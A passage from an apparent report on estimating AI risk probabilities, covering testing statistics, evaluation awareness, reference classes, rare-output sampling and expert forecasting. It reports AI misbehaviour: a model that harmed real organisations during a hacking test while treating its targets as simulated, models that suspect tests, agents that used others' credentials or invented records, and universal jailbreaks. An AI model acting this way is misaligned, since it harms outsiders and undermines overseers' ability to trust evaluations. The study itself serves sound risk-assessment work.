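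Neither paper denied that very reliable software exists. Littlewood and Strigini mentioned American telephone exchanges that reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year. They argued that engineers could not establish that software was this reliable until it had been in use for years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that extreme reliability is hard to demonstrate statistically.

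Butler and Finelli identified an exception for systems that people use rarely but can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, meeting the same requirement would take only about 1.3 years of testing. This exception might cover an AI system that makes one important decision a day, but it would not cover a chatbot with billions of conversations a year, because the tests would have to outnumber the conversations.

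### Self-driving cars

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers. American traffic caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a self-driving fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95 percent confidence. That would take 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, about twelve and a half years.

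Injuries are much more common than deaths, so they take fewer miles to measure. Self-driving cars from the company Waymo have now driven far enough for the rate of serious-injury crashes to be measured instead of forecast. Kusano and colleagues (2025), researchers at Waymo, analysed 56.7 million miles that its cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than they would have expected from human drivers in the same areas.

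Crash risk for self-driving cars can be estimated from miles driven because every mile is real use and a serious crash leaves evidence, such as damaged cars, police reports and insurance claims. The results can also be compared with human drivers' records. A chatbot accumulates interactions far faster than a car accumulates miles, but if it helps somebody plan a fraud, the harm happens later and somewhere else, and the developer may never hear of it.

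Even a measured accident rate for self-driving cars applies only to the roads and software that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on the damage this could do. Anyone relying only on an accident-free record therefore has to start counting again after each update.

### How tests differ from use

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are a random sample of real use, which trials of AI systems usually aren't. Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability depends on the environment in which it is used, and said they knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

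For example, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the simulated network in all 12 attempts at AISI's hacking test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. If its true success rate were below 78 percent, 12 successes in a row would happen less than 5 percent of the time. So the test measures the success rate fairly precisely for this network under these conditions.

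Some of the test conditions made the attack easier, though. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no staff were responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the model a better starting position than AISI intended. But the network also had none of the neglected old machines that make many real companies easier to attack. To estimate the success rate against real companies, an analyst would have to adjust the 78 percent down for the first three conditions and up for the last, and the test does not show by how much.

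Estimates can also go out of date quickly as models improve. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into this network, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. After the newer models succeeded, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date.

The likelihood of misuse is also hard to estimate because attackers don't pick their inputs at random. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's filter. Ordinary users will rarely stumble on it, but an attacker who finds it can use it every time and can publish it. AISI's testers found a way round the safeguards of every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The time they needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general method of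 getting round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between two generations of models, from minutes to several hours. For misuse, this time is a more useful measurement than the share of random prompts that get through, because it indicates how much effort an attack takes, though not how many people are willing to make that effort.

Attackers and defenders also react to each other, and to forecasts. If an agency predicts 3,000 successful ransomware attacks next year, firms may repair their software in response, and only 1,500 attacks may succeed. The outcome then can't show whether the forecast was right when the agency made it. Attackers may also abandon a method that defenders have learned to block, so a safeguard that stops 90 percent of attacks in its first month may stop far fewer a year later. The published risk models mostly leave these reactions out.

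### Models that recognise tests

A pump does not work better because an inspector is watching. An AI model might behave better, or worse, when it recognises a test.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes a decline in several properties that help people oversee these systems. In 96 percent of runs of one AISI pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

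Suppose a model completes 1,000 test runs without a failure, but suspects a test in 960 of them. If the suspicion made no difference to its behavior, its failure rate is below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. If the model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, only the other 40 runs are informative, and the upper bound rises to about 7 percent, more than 20 times higher.

That is the worst case, since a model can consider the possibility of a test without acting on it. Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect on behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43 percent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36 percent of those for Opus 5.5, internal readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a specific choice it made. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave hardly any information on how much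 the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

It is not obvious whether tests overstate or understate how often a model will misbehave in real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models that often reason about how someone is evaluating them. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models usefully even when it gives the wrong rate of misbehavior for each of them.

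A model can also treat real life as a test. In July 2026 AISI gave Mythos 5, with its cyber safeguards off, a hacking exercise that had a simulated target but a real internet connection. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). That is 21 percent of runs, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 10 to 36 percent.

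AISI then recreated the situation in simulations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even when a model seems to believe it is in a simulation. Dismissing all such behaviour as an artefact of testing would have meant ignoring the nine runs that affected real people.

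### The choice of a reference class

When analysts can't determine a probability by testing, they often use the rate from a set of similar cases, called a reference class. Even the weather forecast that Gasiola and colleagues discuss can depend on a reference class, because someone has to decide which past days count as similar.

Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for a simple case. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, an observer with no prior opinion should put the chance that it succeeds next time at

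(n + 1) / (n + 2).

Suppose an AI developer has released ten models and none has caused a catastrophe. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8 percent, that the next one will. If the analyst instead counts 1,000 safe models from the whole industry, the chance falls to about 0.1 percent. If the analyst counts a million safe software products, it falls to about one in a million. All three calculations are correct, but the records do not show which class to use. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that choosing would require a convincing measure of how similar two products are, and that they knew of none.

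Other current models are a poor reference class for some purposes, because they differ so much. The security company Gray Swan tested how often hidden instructions could hijack a model. The attacks succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 percent against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. An average of such rates would poorly predict the rate for almost any new model.

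The previous model from the same developer is usually a better guide, except when a new model's abilities jump. GPT-5.6 Sol's record of failures would have suggested that its successors had little chance of breaking into AISI's network. Mowshowitz expects a similar jump in biology at some point and doubts that Anthropic's current assessment method will detect it in advance.

Analysts can try several reference classes and report the range of estimates. In the example above, the range runs from one in a million to 8 percent. That is too wide for most decisions, but the release record alone doesn't support a narrower range. Experts who forecast AI risks must also choose a reference class, whether or not they mention it.

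### Scenarios missing from the list

When an estimate leaves out scenarios, the usual remedy is to search more thoroughly and methodically, but Ziosi and colleagues note that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. The list is also harder to complete for a general-purpose model than for a reactor, because what the model can do depends on the prompt, its tools and the software around it. For example, a company that connects an existing model to its payment system creates new scenarios without changing the model.

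An assessor listing possible harms from Mythos 5 could easily have missed the July incident. The list might have included criminals misusing the model and the model sabotaging its own developer, but harm to outsiders during a government safety test fits neither category.

Past surprises give a rough idea of how much a list of harm scenarios omits. Suppose analysts write their list in January, and 20 incidents have happened by December, three of which match nothing on the list. Next year's estimate should then be about 18 percent (3/17) higher than the total for a similar list. This correction works for frequent, moderate harms but is much less reliable for catastrophes, which are too rare to provide a count. Unforeseen events may also do more damage than listed ones because nobody has prepared for them.

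### The chance that the analysis is wrong

A very small calculated probability raises a different problem. In *Probing the Improbable*, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg (2010) pointed out that the analysis itself may contain a mistake, and that the chance of this can be far larger than the probability the analysis produced. The overall probability of a disaster is

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed),

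where "sound" and "flawed" refer to the analysis. Suppose engineers calculate a risk of one in a billion. There is a one-in-a-thousand chance that their analysis is wrong, and if it is, the risk is one in a thousand. The overall probability is then

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001,

or about one in a million. This is 1,000 times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Improving the calculated risk to one in a trillion would make almost no difference. Checking the analysis until the chance of a flaw was one in 10,000 would reduce the total to about one in ten million.

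Careful work sometimes contains serious mistakes. In 1954 American physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, code-named Castle Bravo, to release about 6 megatons of energy. It released 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the explosion, an error that more precision in the rest of the calculation would not have fixed.

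The argument depends heavily on the risk if the analysis is flawed, which is its hardest input to estimate. Many flaws are harmless, and some make a risk look larger than it is. If the risk given a flaw were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. For a familiar activity, history helps to limit this input. If thousands of similar bridges have stood for a century, an error in the calculations for one of them probably does not mean it will collapse. A new kind of AI system has no such history.

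A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw also looks too low for AI. Anthropic's first risk report relied partly on bioweapon filters that the company later discovered had been off for some contractors. Only a handful of such reports exist, so one known error suggests that flaws are much more common than that. With a 10 percent chance of a flaw and the same one-in-a-thousand risk if a flaw exists, the total risk would be at least one in 10,000, whatever the calculation produced.

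A second, independent argument for a system's safety can reduce the risk of relying on a mistaken one. If each of two arguments has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong and they share no assumptions, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. Two arguments that rely on a model's behaviour in tests are not independent, because both may be wrong if the model recognised the tests.

### Estimating rare outputs

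Researchers have also looked for ways to estimate rare failures without running millions of random trials. One is importance sampling, in which testers choose inputs that are likely to cause a failure and then correct for how rarely those inputs occur in normal use. Suppose a certain trick appears in one query in a million. Testers run 1,000 queries that use it, and 200 get a harmful answer. The trick then leads to a harmful answer in about 0.2 × one in a million queries, or one in five million. Random testing would need five million queries, on average, to find a single case.

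Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024). They used small models and a simple event, the model choosing one particular token (a word or piece of a word) as its next output. They measured true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000 using about four billion random samples, then tested how well other methods could estimate them with only about 65,000 runs.

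Importance sampling worked best. The other approach fitted a curve to the scores a model calculates for each possible token, and extrapolated it to the rare event. It also beat random sampling. The experiment was much simpler than real use, because Wu and Hilton had defined exactly how often each input occurred, and nobody has such a description of what the public will type.

Jones and colleagues (2025) worked with more realistic requests. For each test query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond in a particular harmful way, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Most of these probabilities were tiny, but the highest one rose in a regular way as the number of queries grew, so they could extrapolate it. In an invented example, the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million (10⁻⁸) chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst of 10,000 has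 a one-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has halved, from −8 to −4. If it halves again with the next hundredfold increase, the worst of a million queries will have a one-in-100 chance.

The forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many queries as the tests did. For dangerous information, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. A developer could use forecasts this accurate to predict that a problem will appear after release, but not to check whether a model stays under a limit only slightly above the forecast.

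The method assumes that later queries resemble earlier ones. This assumption fails if an attacker invents a new kind of attack. The method also covers only harmful behaviours that the researchers thought to measure.

Sampling the same request repeatedly can also miss rare harmful answers. In the experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gave no harmful answer to about 26 percent of the harmful requests in 10,000 attempts at each. For each of those requests, the 3/n bound shows only that the rate of harmful answers is below 3 in 10,000. If people made one of these requests a million times, they might still get up to 300 harmful answers.

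OpenAI uses AI agents to search for rare failures by repeatedly changing a task until a model misbehaves. The agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing records to replace lost data. Such a search can reveal a scenario that risk assessors had not listed, but it does not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how often ordinary work would lead to the same situation.

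### Which harms are easier to measure

Analysts can estimate the likelihood of a harm much more accurately when the harm is frequent, visible and easy to trace to the AI system.

| Harm | What analysts can count | What they have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes of self-driving cars | Crashes per million miles | Rates in new cities and after software updates |
| Harmful answers to known requests | Harmful answers per 1,000 requests | New tricks, and what people do with the answers |
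| Fraud and ransomware | Reported attacks and losses | How much AI contributed, and how many victims stay silent |
| AI agents exceeding their permissions | Incidents that monitoring detects | Incidents that it misses |
| An epidemic started with AI's help | Results of tests and laboratory trials | How many people try, and how often they succeed |
| Loss of control over an AI system | Misbehaviour in tests | Behaviour outside tests, and whether it would lead to catastrophe |

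Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm that AI has caused, which makes their risk models hard to check. They also do not claim that their method works for diffuse harms such as labour market disruption, where many small effects add up over years and there is no single chain of events to model.

Developers who rate likelihood in words face the same difficulties, but their readers can't see them. In the example of the 1,000 clean runs, a developer could rate the risk "low" without mentioning the 960 runs in which the model suspected a test. With the same evidence, the developer could instead write "below 0.3 percent if the suspicion made no difference, and below 7 percent if it did", which would show readers how much the estimate depends on whether the suspicion changed the model's behavior.

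A capability grade such as OpenAI's "High" avoids some of the uncertainty by leaving out likelihood. But the grade still depends on tests that the model may recognise as tests, and whoever decides whether to release the model still has to judge how likely an attack is.

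## How reliable are experts' probabilities of harm from AI?

When analysts can't estimate how likely a harm is from tests and accident records, they ask specialists, and much of an AI risk model depends on the answers. These answers vary with how the analyst asks the question. Researchers have started to check some of them against what later happened, with mixed results.

### The IDEA protocol

When an analyst simply asks a few experts for a number and averages the replies, the experts may misread the question, defer to the most senior person in the room, or lack evidence that a colleague has. The IDEA protocol is designed to prevent these problems in four steps: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. It is a variant of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately over several rounds and see each other's answers in between. Murray and colleagues used the IDEA protocol for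 their model of ransomware attacks on small firms. They approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part.

First, each expert investigates a question alone, for instance how many gangs would attack small firms if they had an AI system that could solve a certain hacking task. The expert writes down reasons, a best guess, a range, and how confident they are that the range contains the true number. Experts choose their own level of confidence because people who are asked for a range at a set level, such as 90 percent, tend to make it too narrow. The model then uses a wider distribution for an expert who is 60 percent sure that the number is between 40 and 90 gangs than for one who is 90 percent sure.

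The experts then discuss their estimates. Murray and colleagues held this discussion in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. Afterwards each expert makes a second estimate in private, and the analysts combine these second estimates into one result.

Suppose three experts first estimate the number of gangs at 60, 60 and 200, an average of about 107. During the discussion, the third expert mentions having included gangs that attack only large companies, then lowers the estimate to 80, and the average falls to about 67. If the third expert had instead known of new gangs that the other two had missed, the other two should have raised their estimates.

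The protocol doesn't catch every mistake. One of the nine experts gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were far from the group average, as they should if they took the disagreement seriously. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. It measures how experts respond to disagreement rather than their accuracy, since all nine could be wrong together.

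### How calibration is scored

To find out whether experts are right, somebody has to compare many of their probabilities with outcomes. A forecaster is well calibrated if about one in ten of the events they consider 10 percent likely happen, about six in ten of those they consider 60 percent likely, and so on. A common overall measure is the Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose three people forecast the same 100 events, of which ten happen.

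| Forecaster | Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 percent for every event | 0.090 |
| B | 30 percent for every event | 0.130 |
| C | 60 percent for ten events, of which six happen, and 4 percent for the other 90, of which four happen | 0.062 |

Forecaster B expects three times as many events as occur. Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a likely event from an unlikely one. Forecaster C is also well calibrated and can tell them apart, so C's forecasts are the most useful.

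*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (2024) reports that in geopolitical tournaments, the pooled forecasts of superforecasters scored 0.146 and those of regular forecasters 0.195. Some tournaments use a version of the score that doubles every value, so these two figures can be compared with each other but may not be comparable with those in the table. The paper warns that tournament questions are unusually clear. For example, "Will country X enter a recession in the next year?" has a definite answer by a definite date, unlike many questions about harm from AI.

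### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, nuclear war, climate and pandemics to make forecasts over several months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, quote the results for human extinction caused by AI before 2100. The median AI expert said 3 percent, and the middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25 to 12 percent. The median superforecaster said 0.38 percent, and three quarters of that group said 1 percent or less. The organisers paid participants to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

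The two groups' estimates were much closer for a catastrophe from a natural pathogen. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters' median was 1 percent and the biology experts' was 0.85 percent. Both groups could consult a long history of natural epidemics, but there is no history of AI catastrophes.

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group gave to the AI results that occurred.

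| Result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. These four results share a cause, the general speed of AI development, so they are weaker evidence than four independent errors would be. But an earlier experiment had similar results. Between 2021 and 2023 the researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters guessed too low. By the second year machine learning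 researchers' forecasts had improved, while the superforecasters' were still too low.

Across all 38 questions, which also covered energy and weapons, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. As individuals, neither group beat two crude rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts did not beat the trend rule either, but it was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast, which supports the last step of the IDEA protocol.

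The correlations between accuracy on short-term questions and views on risk by 2100 were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term estimates to trust, but the record so far gives almost no help in choosing between estimates of 3 percent and 0.38 percent.

### Two studies of biological risk

Estimates for the next few years are easier to check, at least in part. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They also estimated how that chance would change if AI gained certain abilities. The experts' median estimates follow.

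| Situation | Chance of the epidemic in 2028 |
|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but AI companies block jailbreaks and the law requires DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders | 0.4% |

Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who takes the experts' answers literally should then have raised the estimate from 0.3 to 1.5 percent.

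*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey, conducted after o3's result, of a second panel of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The event was slightly broader than the first panel's, because it included outbreaks that cost $1 trillion without killing 100,000 people, but the median was again 0.3 percent. Perhaps the new panel was less worried, or perhaps the virology test seemed less important once a model had passed it. In either case, experts' estimates of what the risk will be if AI can do X are a poor guide to what experts will think once AI can do X.

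Estimates also varied widely around the median. A quarter of the second panel put the risk at 0.005 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 1 percent or more, at least 200 times as high.

The same panel predicted the result of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. In the trial, 5.2 percent of those with AI completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6 percent of those with only the internet. The median forecasts were 27 percent with AI and 12 percent without. Virologists were the least accurate, forecasting 40 percent with AI and 30 percent without, and superforecasters were the most accurate, forecasting 16 and 8 percent. One trial with so few successes can't show that superforecasters are better at such questions, and Parry and colleagues don't claim that it does.

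Three months later, 65 of the participants learned the result and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, so the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. The estimates also moved closer together, perhaps because participants had learned from the trial or because they had seen each other's estimates.

People forecasting AI have underestimated its scores on written tests and overestimated how much it would help beginners in a laboratory. An analyst who raised every expert estimate to correct for the first error would have made the forecast for the laboratory trial even worse.

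### The MIT study of 24 risks

The largest recent survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), covers many kinds of harm. It was a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts from 37 countries, run between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks in their own field, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of severity, according to how likely they thought each level was in the next five years. An expert who gave 10 points to "negligible", 25 to "minor", 35 to "substantial", 20 to "severe" and 10 to "catastrophic" would be estimating a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. This method records the expert's uncertainty, which a single rating of "substantial" would leave out.

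The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments took no additional measures. The highest averages were 21.5 percent for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21 percent for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, cost-effective measures, both fell to about 12 percent, but no risk's average fell below 5 percent.

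These numbers are far higher than those in the biorisk studies. A 21 percent chance over five years is equivalent to about 4.6 percent a year, 15 times the 0.3 percent that both panels gave for a man-made epidemic. Most of the difference probably comes from the definition of the event. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the study, defined a catastrophe for the experts as any one of several outcomes, including more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, and "global loss of privacy". Losses of $100 billion are much easier to imagine than a million deaths. In a pilot, the researchers had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. They did not raise the top of the "severe" level to match, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level.

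The 95 percent interval for the average estimate for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9 to 26.4 percent. It shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how uncertain the risk is. Experts disagreed most about how many points to give to catastrophe, so a few very high answers may have pulled up the mean, as with the ransomware losses.

Combining the 18 risks as if they were independent would also be wrong. It would give at least an 85 percent chance of one or more catastrophes by 2030 (1 − 0.9¹⁸), but many of the risks overlap, so one disaster could count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results this way. They describe the figures as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies, and note that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than most.

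Slattery, one of the researchers, summarized the study in *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026). In a comment on that summary, Vasco Grilo asked whether the answers would have been much different if the question had covered all causes, not just AI. The study has no baseline for a world without AI. If experts also saw a 15 percent chance of extreme concentration of power in such a world, an 18 percent chance "from AI" would mean something quite different.

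### The case against using these probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor, both computer scientists, think governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts in their own decisions. But they argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation. If it bans the release of open-weight models because it puts the probability of extinction at 3 percent, the developers and users who lose out can fairly ask how it arrived at that figure.

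Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could arrive at a probability of extinction from AI. The first is to derive it from past cases, as car insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction caused by AI closely enough to serve as a reference class. The second is to derive it from a tested theory. This works for asteroids, because astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and can estimate how large an asteroid would have to be to cause a global catastrophe. Nobody has a comparable theory of how AI and its regulation will develop. The third is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In their view, the written reasons that tournament participants gave for their estimates were speculation of the sort anybody might offer.

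Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no track record can show skill at estimating very rare events, though a good record might otherwise justify trusting someone's judgement. They imagine two forecasters who each assess a different set of events. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same but never goes below 1 percent, and so overstates every rarer risk. It would take about a trillion forecasts to be 95 percent sure that the first would get the better Brier score, because overstating the rarer risks worsens the second's score by only about 0.0000003 points per event on average, far less than the effect of luck.

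This argument is right about overall scores but wrong that such overestimates can never be detected, because an evaluator can look at the 1 percent forecasts alone. If a forecaster gave 300 unrelated events a 1 percent chance each, and those forecasts were right, there would be only about a 5 percent chance that none of the events happened. Someone could collect 300 such forecasts for moderately rare harms such as large data breaches, but not for extinction.

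Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules might also raise estimates. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so Narayanan and Kapoor think it is rational for uncertain forecasters to pick the high end of their range. But picking the high end isn't necessarily a bias. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent should report the average, about 0.5 percent, which is near the high end whatever the scoring rule.

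### Replies

Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, answers that everybody who takes a position on AI policy already has an estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor called the risk "negligible" and argued that restricting AI development would increase it. Both statements are vague forecasts. Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, would prefer people to state numbers so that others can see how much their estimates differ.

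Stating probabilities also lets people compare how much an event would change their views. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another at 10 percent. They agree that they would worry more if a huge AI-assisted cyberattack shut down the American power grid for a day. After such an attack, the first might raise their estimate to one in a thousand, and the second only to 10.2 percent, because they had expected it all along. By comparing changes like these, the two can find out which event would bring their views closer.

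Hickman also defends forecasts of events that seem unique. In December 2021 the average forecaster on Metaculus gave a 34 percent chance that Russia would invade Ukraine by the end of 2022. The figure was 45 percent in late January and reached 70 percent on 11 February, two weeks before the invasion, while some newspapers were still publishing articles that ruled it out. This example is a good reason not to dismiss judgement altogether, but it is a single success, and troops on a border are better evidence than anyone has about extinction from AI.

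A further reply is that decisions imply probabilities whether or not anybody writes them down. Suppose a rule on screening DNA orders would cost $1 billion a year and halve the yearly chance p of an epidemic that would cost $1 trillion. It is worth its cost if

0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $1 billion,

that is, if p is more than 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that.

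This calculation also shows when an unreliable estimate is good enough. The middle half of the estimates from Parry and colleagues' panel ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent in the first survey, which is too wide to settle whether to adopt the rule. But if the rule cost only $10 million a year, it would be worth having at any risk above 0.002 percent, and the estimates of at least three quarters of the panel would justify it. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves favour policies that make sense across a range of estimates, and Hickman responds by asking which range they mean.

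Some people argue that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies action. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* contends that a 1 percent chance of developing, within a decade, a technology that humanity might not survive would justify precautions and urgent research. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics* (2025) quotes an argument of this type and calls it the "nontrivial probability gambit". A reader who finds one in a million equally plausible has no reason to accept the 1 percent figure, so the argument still needs the justification that Narayanan and Kapoor demand.

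Their objection is much weaker for harms as frequent as ransomware, because people can soon see from the outcomes that an estimate was bad. Epidemics are in between, since researchers can test some of the steps that lead to one but not how many people would try to cause one.

### Narrow questions or one direct question

Even people who want numerical estimates disagree about what to ask experts. In a 2026 exchange, researchers from SaferAI defended their practice of asking about one step at a time, such as how likely a gang is to get into a small firm's network with the help of an AI system of a given ability. A critic thought it would be more accurate to describe the new model to the experts in full and ask how much damage it would do in a year.

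The SaferAI researchers reported that experts found narrow questions easier to think about and agreed more readily on the answers. With a broad question, each expert may picture a different kind of attack, so the analyst can't tell whether they disagree about the risk or are answering different questions. Unlike a direct estimate of the total, narrow answers also show defenders which step to work on.

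The critic gave the agreement little weight, because experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together. SaferAI's method uses one model for all the experts, so this disagreement does not appear in the results.

The critic also objected that the model leaves out things that could completely change the answer. These include the reactions of criminals, firms and governments, defenders' use of AI to find and repair flaws, and kinds of attack that nobody has listed. An expert who answers a direct question can take all of this into account, at least roughly. The SaferAI researchers conceded that their models are too static, but doubted that experts could weigh so many considerations in their heads.

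The researchers also cited work on splitting probability judgements into parts, including O'Hagan (1988) and Kleinmuntz and colleagues (1996). The textbook *Uncertain Judgments* treats these studies as evidence that people give better estimates when they judge the parts separately. The researchers acknowledged that the studies are old and may not apply to models like theirs. They were also unsure whether the gains from better answers to narrow questions remained once those answers were combined.

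Multiplying experts' estimates for each step of an attack can be more or less accurate than asking them for the overall probability directly, depending on how their errors are related. Suppose an attack has nine steps, and experts typically misjudge each step's probability by a factor of 1.3. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.3³, or 2.2 (the exponent is the square root of the number of steps). If the experts overestimate every step by that factor, the product is too high by a factor of 1.3⁹, or more than ten. Compared with a direct estimate that is typically wrong by a factor of five, the product would be more accurate in the first case and less accurate in the second. Even in the first case, it would be that accurate only if the model of the attack included everything important.

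Nobody has compared direct estimates of AI risk with estimates from detailed models. SaferAI would like to use direct estimates to check its detailed models, but has lacked the time and the money to pay enough experts. The comparison could be informative even before anyone knows the true losses. If experts' estimates for the steps in a model imply losses of $95 million a year, but the same experts directly estimate $300 million, they are probably considering something the model omits, and the analyst can ask them what it is.

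### Language models as estimators

Experts are scarce and expensive, so some researchers have asked language models instead. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that superforecasters were still ahead of AI models in March 2026 on ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares the forecasts of people and AI models. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. Only a fraction of the questions, mostly short-term ones, had answers by then, and developers have released much stronger models since.

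Murray and colleagues compared estimates from Claude Sonnet 4.5, playing five invented security experts, with those of their nine human specialists. The model's probabilities were close to the humans', but its quantities were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps compound when the quantities are multiplied together, so if a model's estimates of attackers, attempts and damage are each half the human figure, its estimate of the total loss is an eighth as large.

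For some quantities, Claude also predicted that an AI system that could solve a hard task would help attackers less than one that could solve only an easier task, although its instructions stated that the first system could solve both. The humans mostly avoided this mistake, perhaps because they saw all the tasks together.

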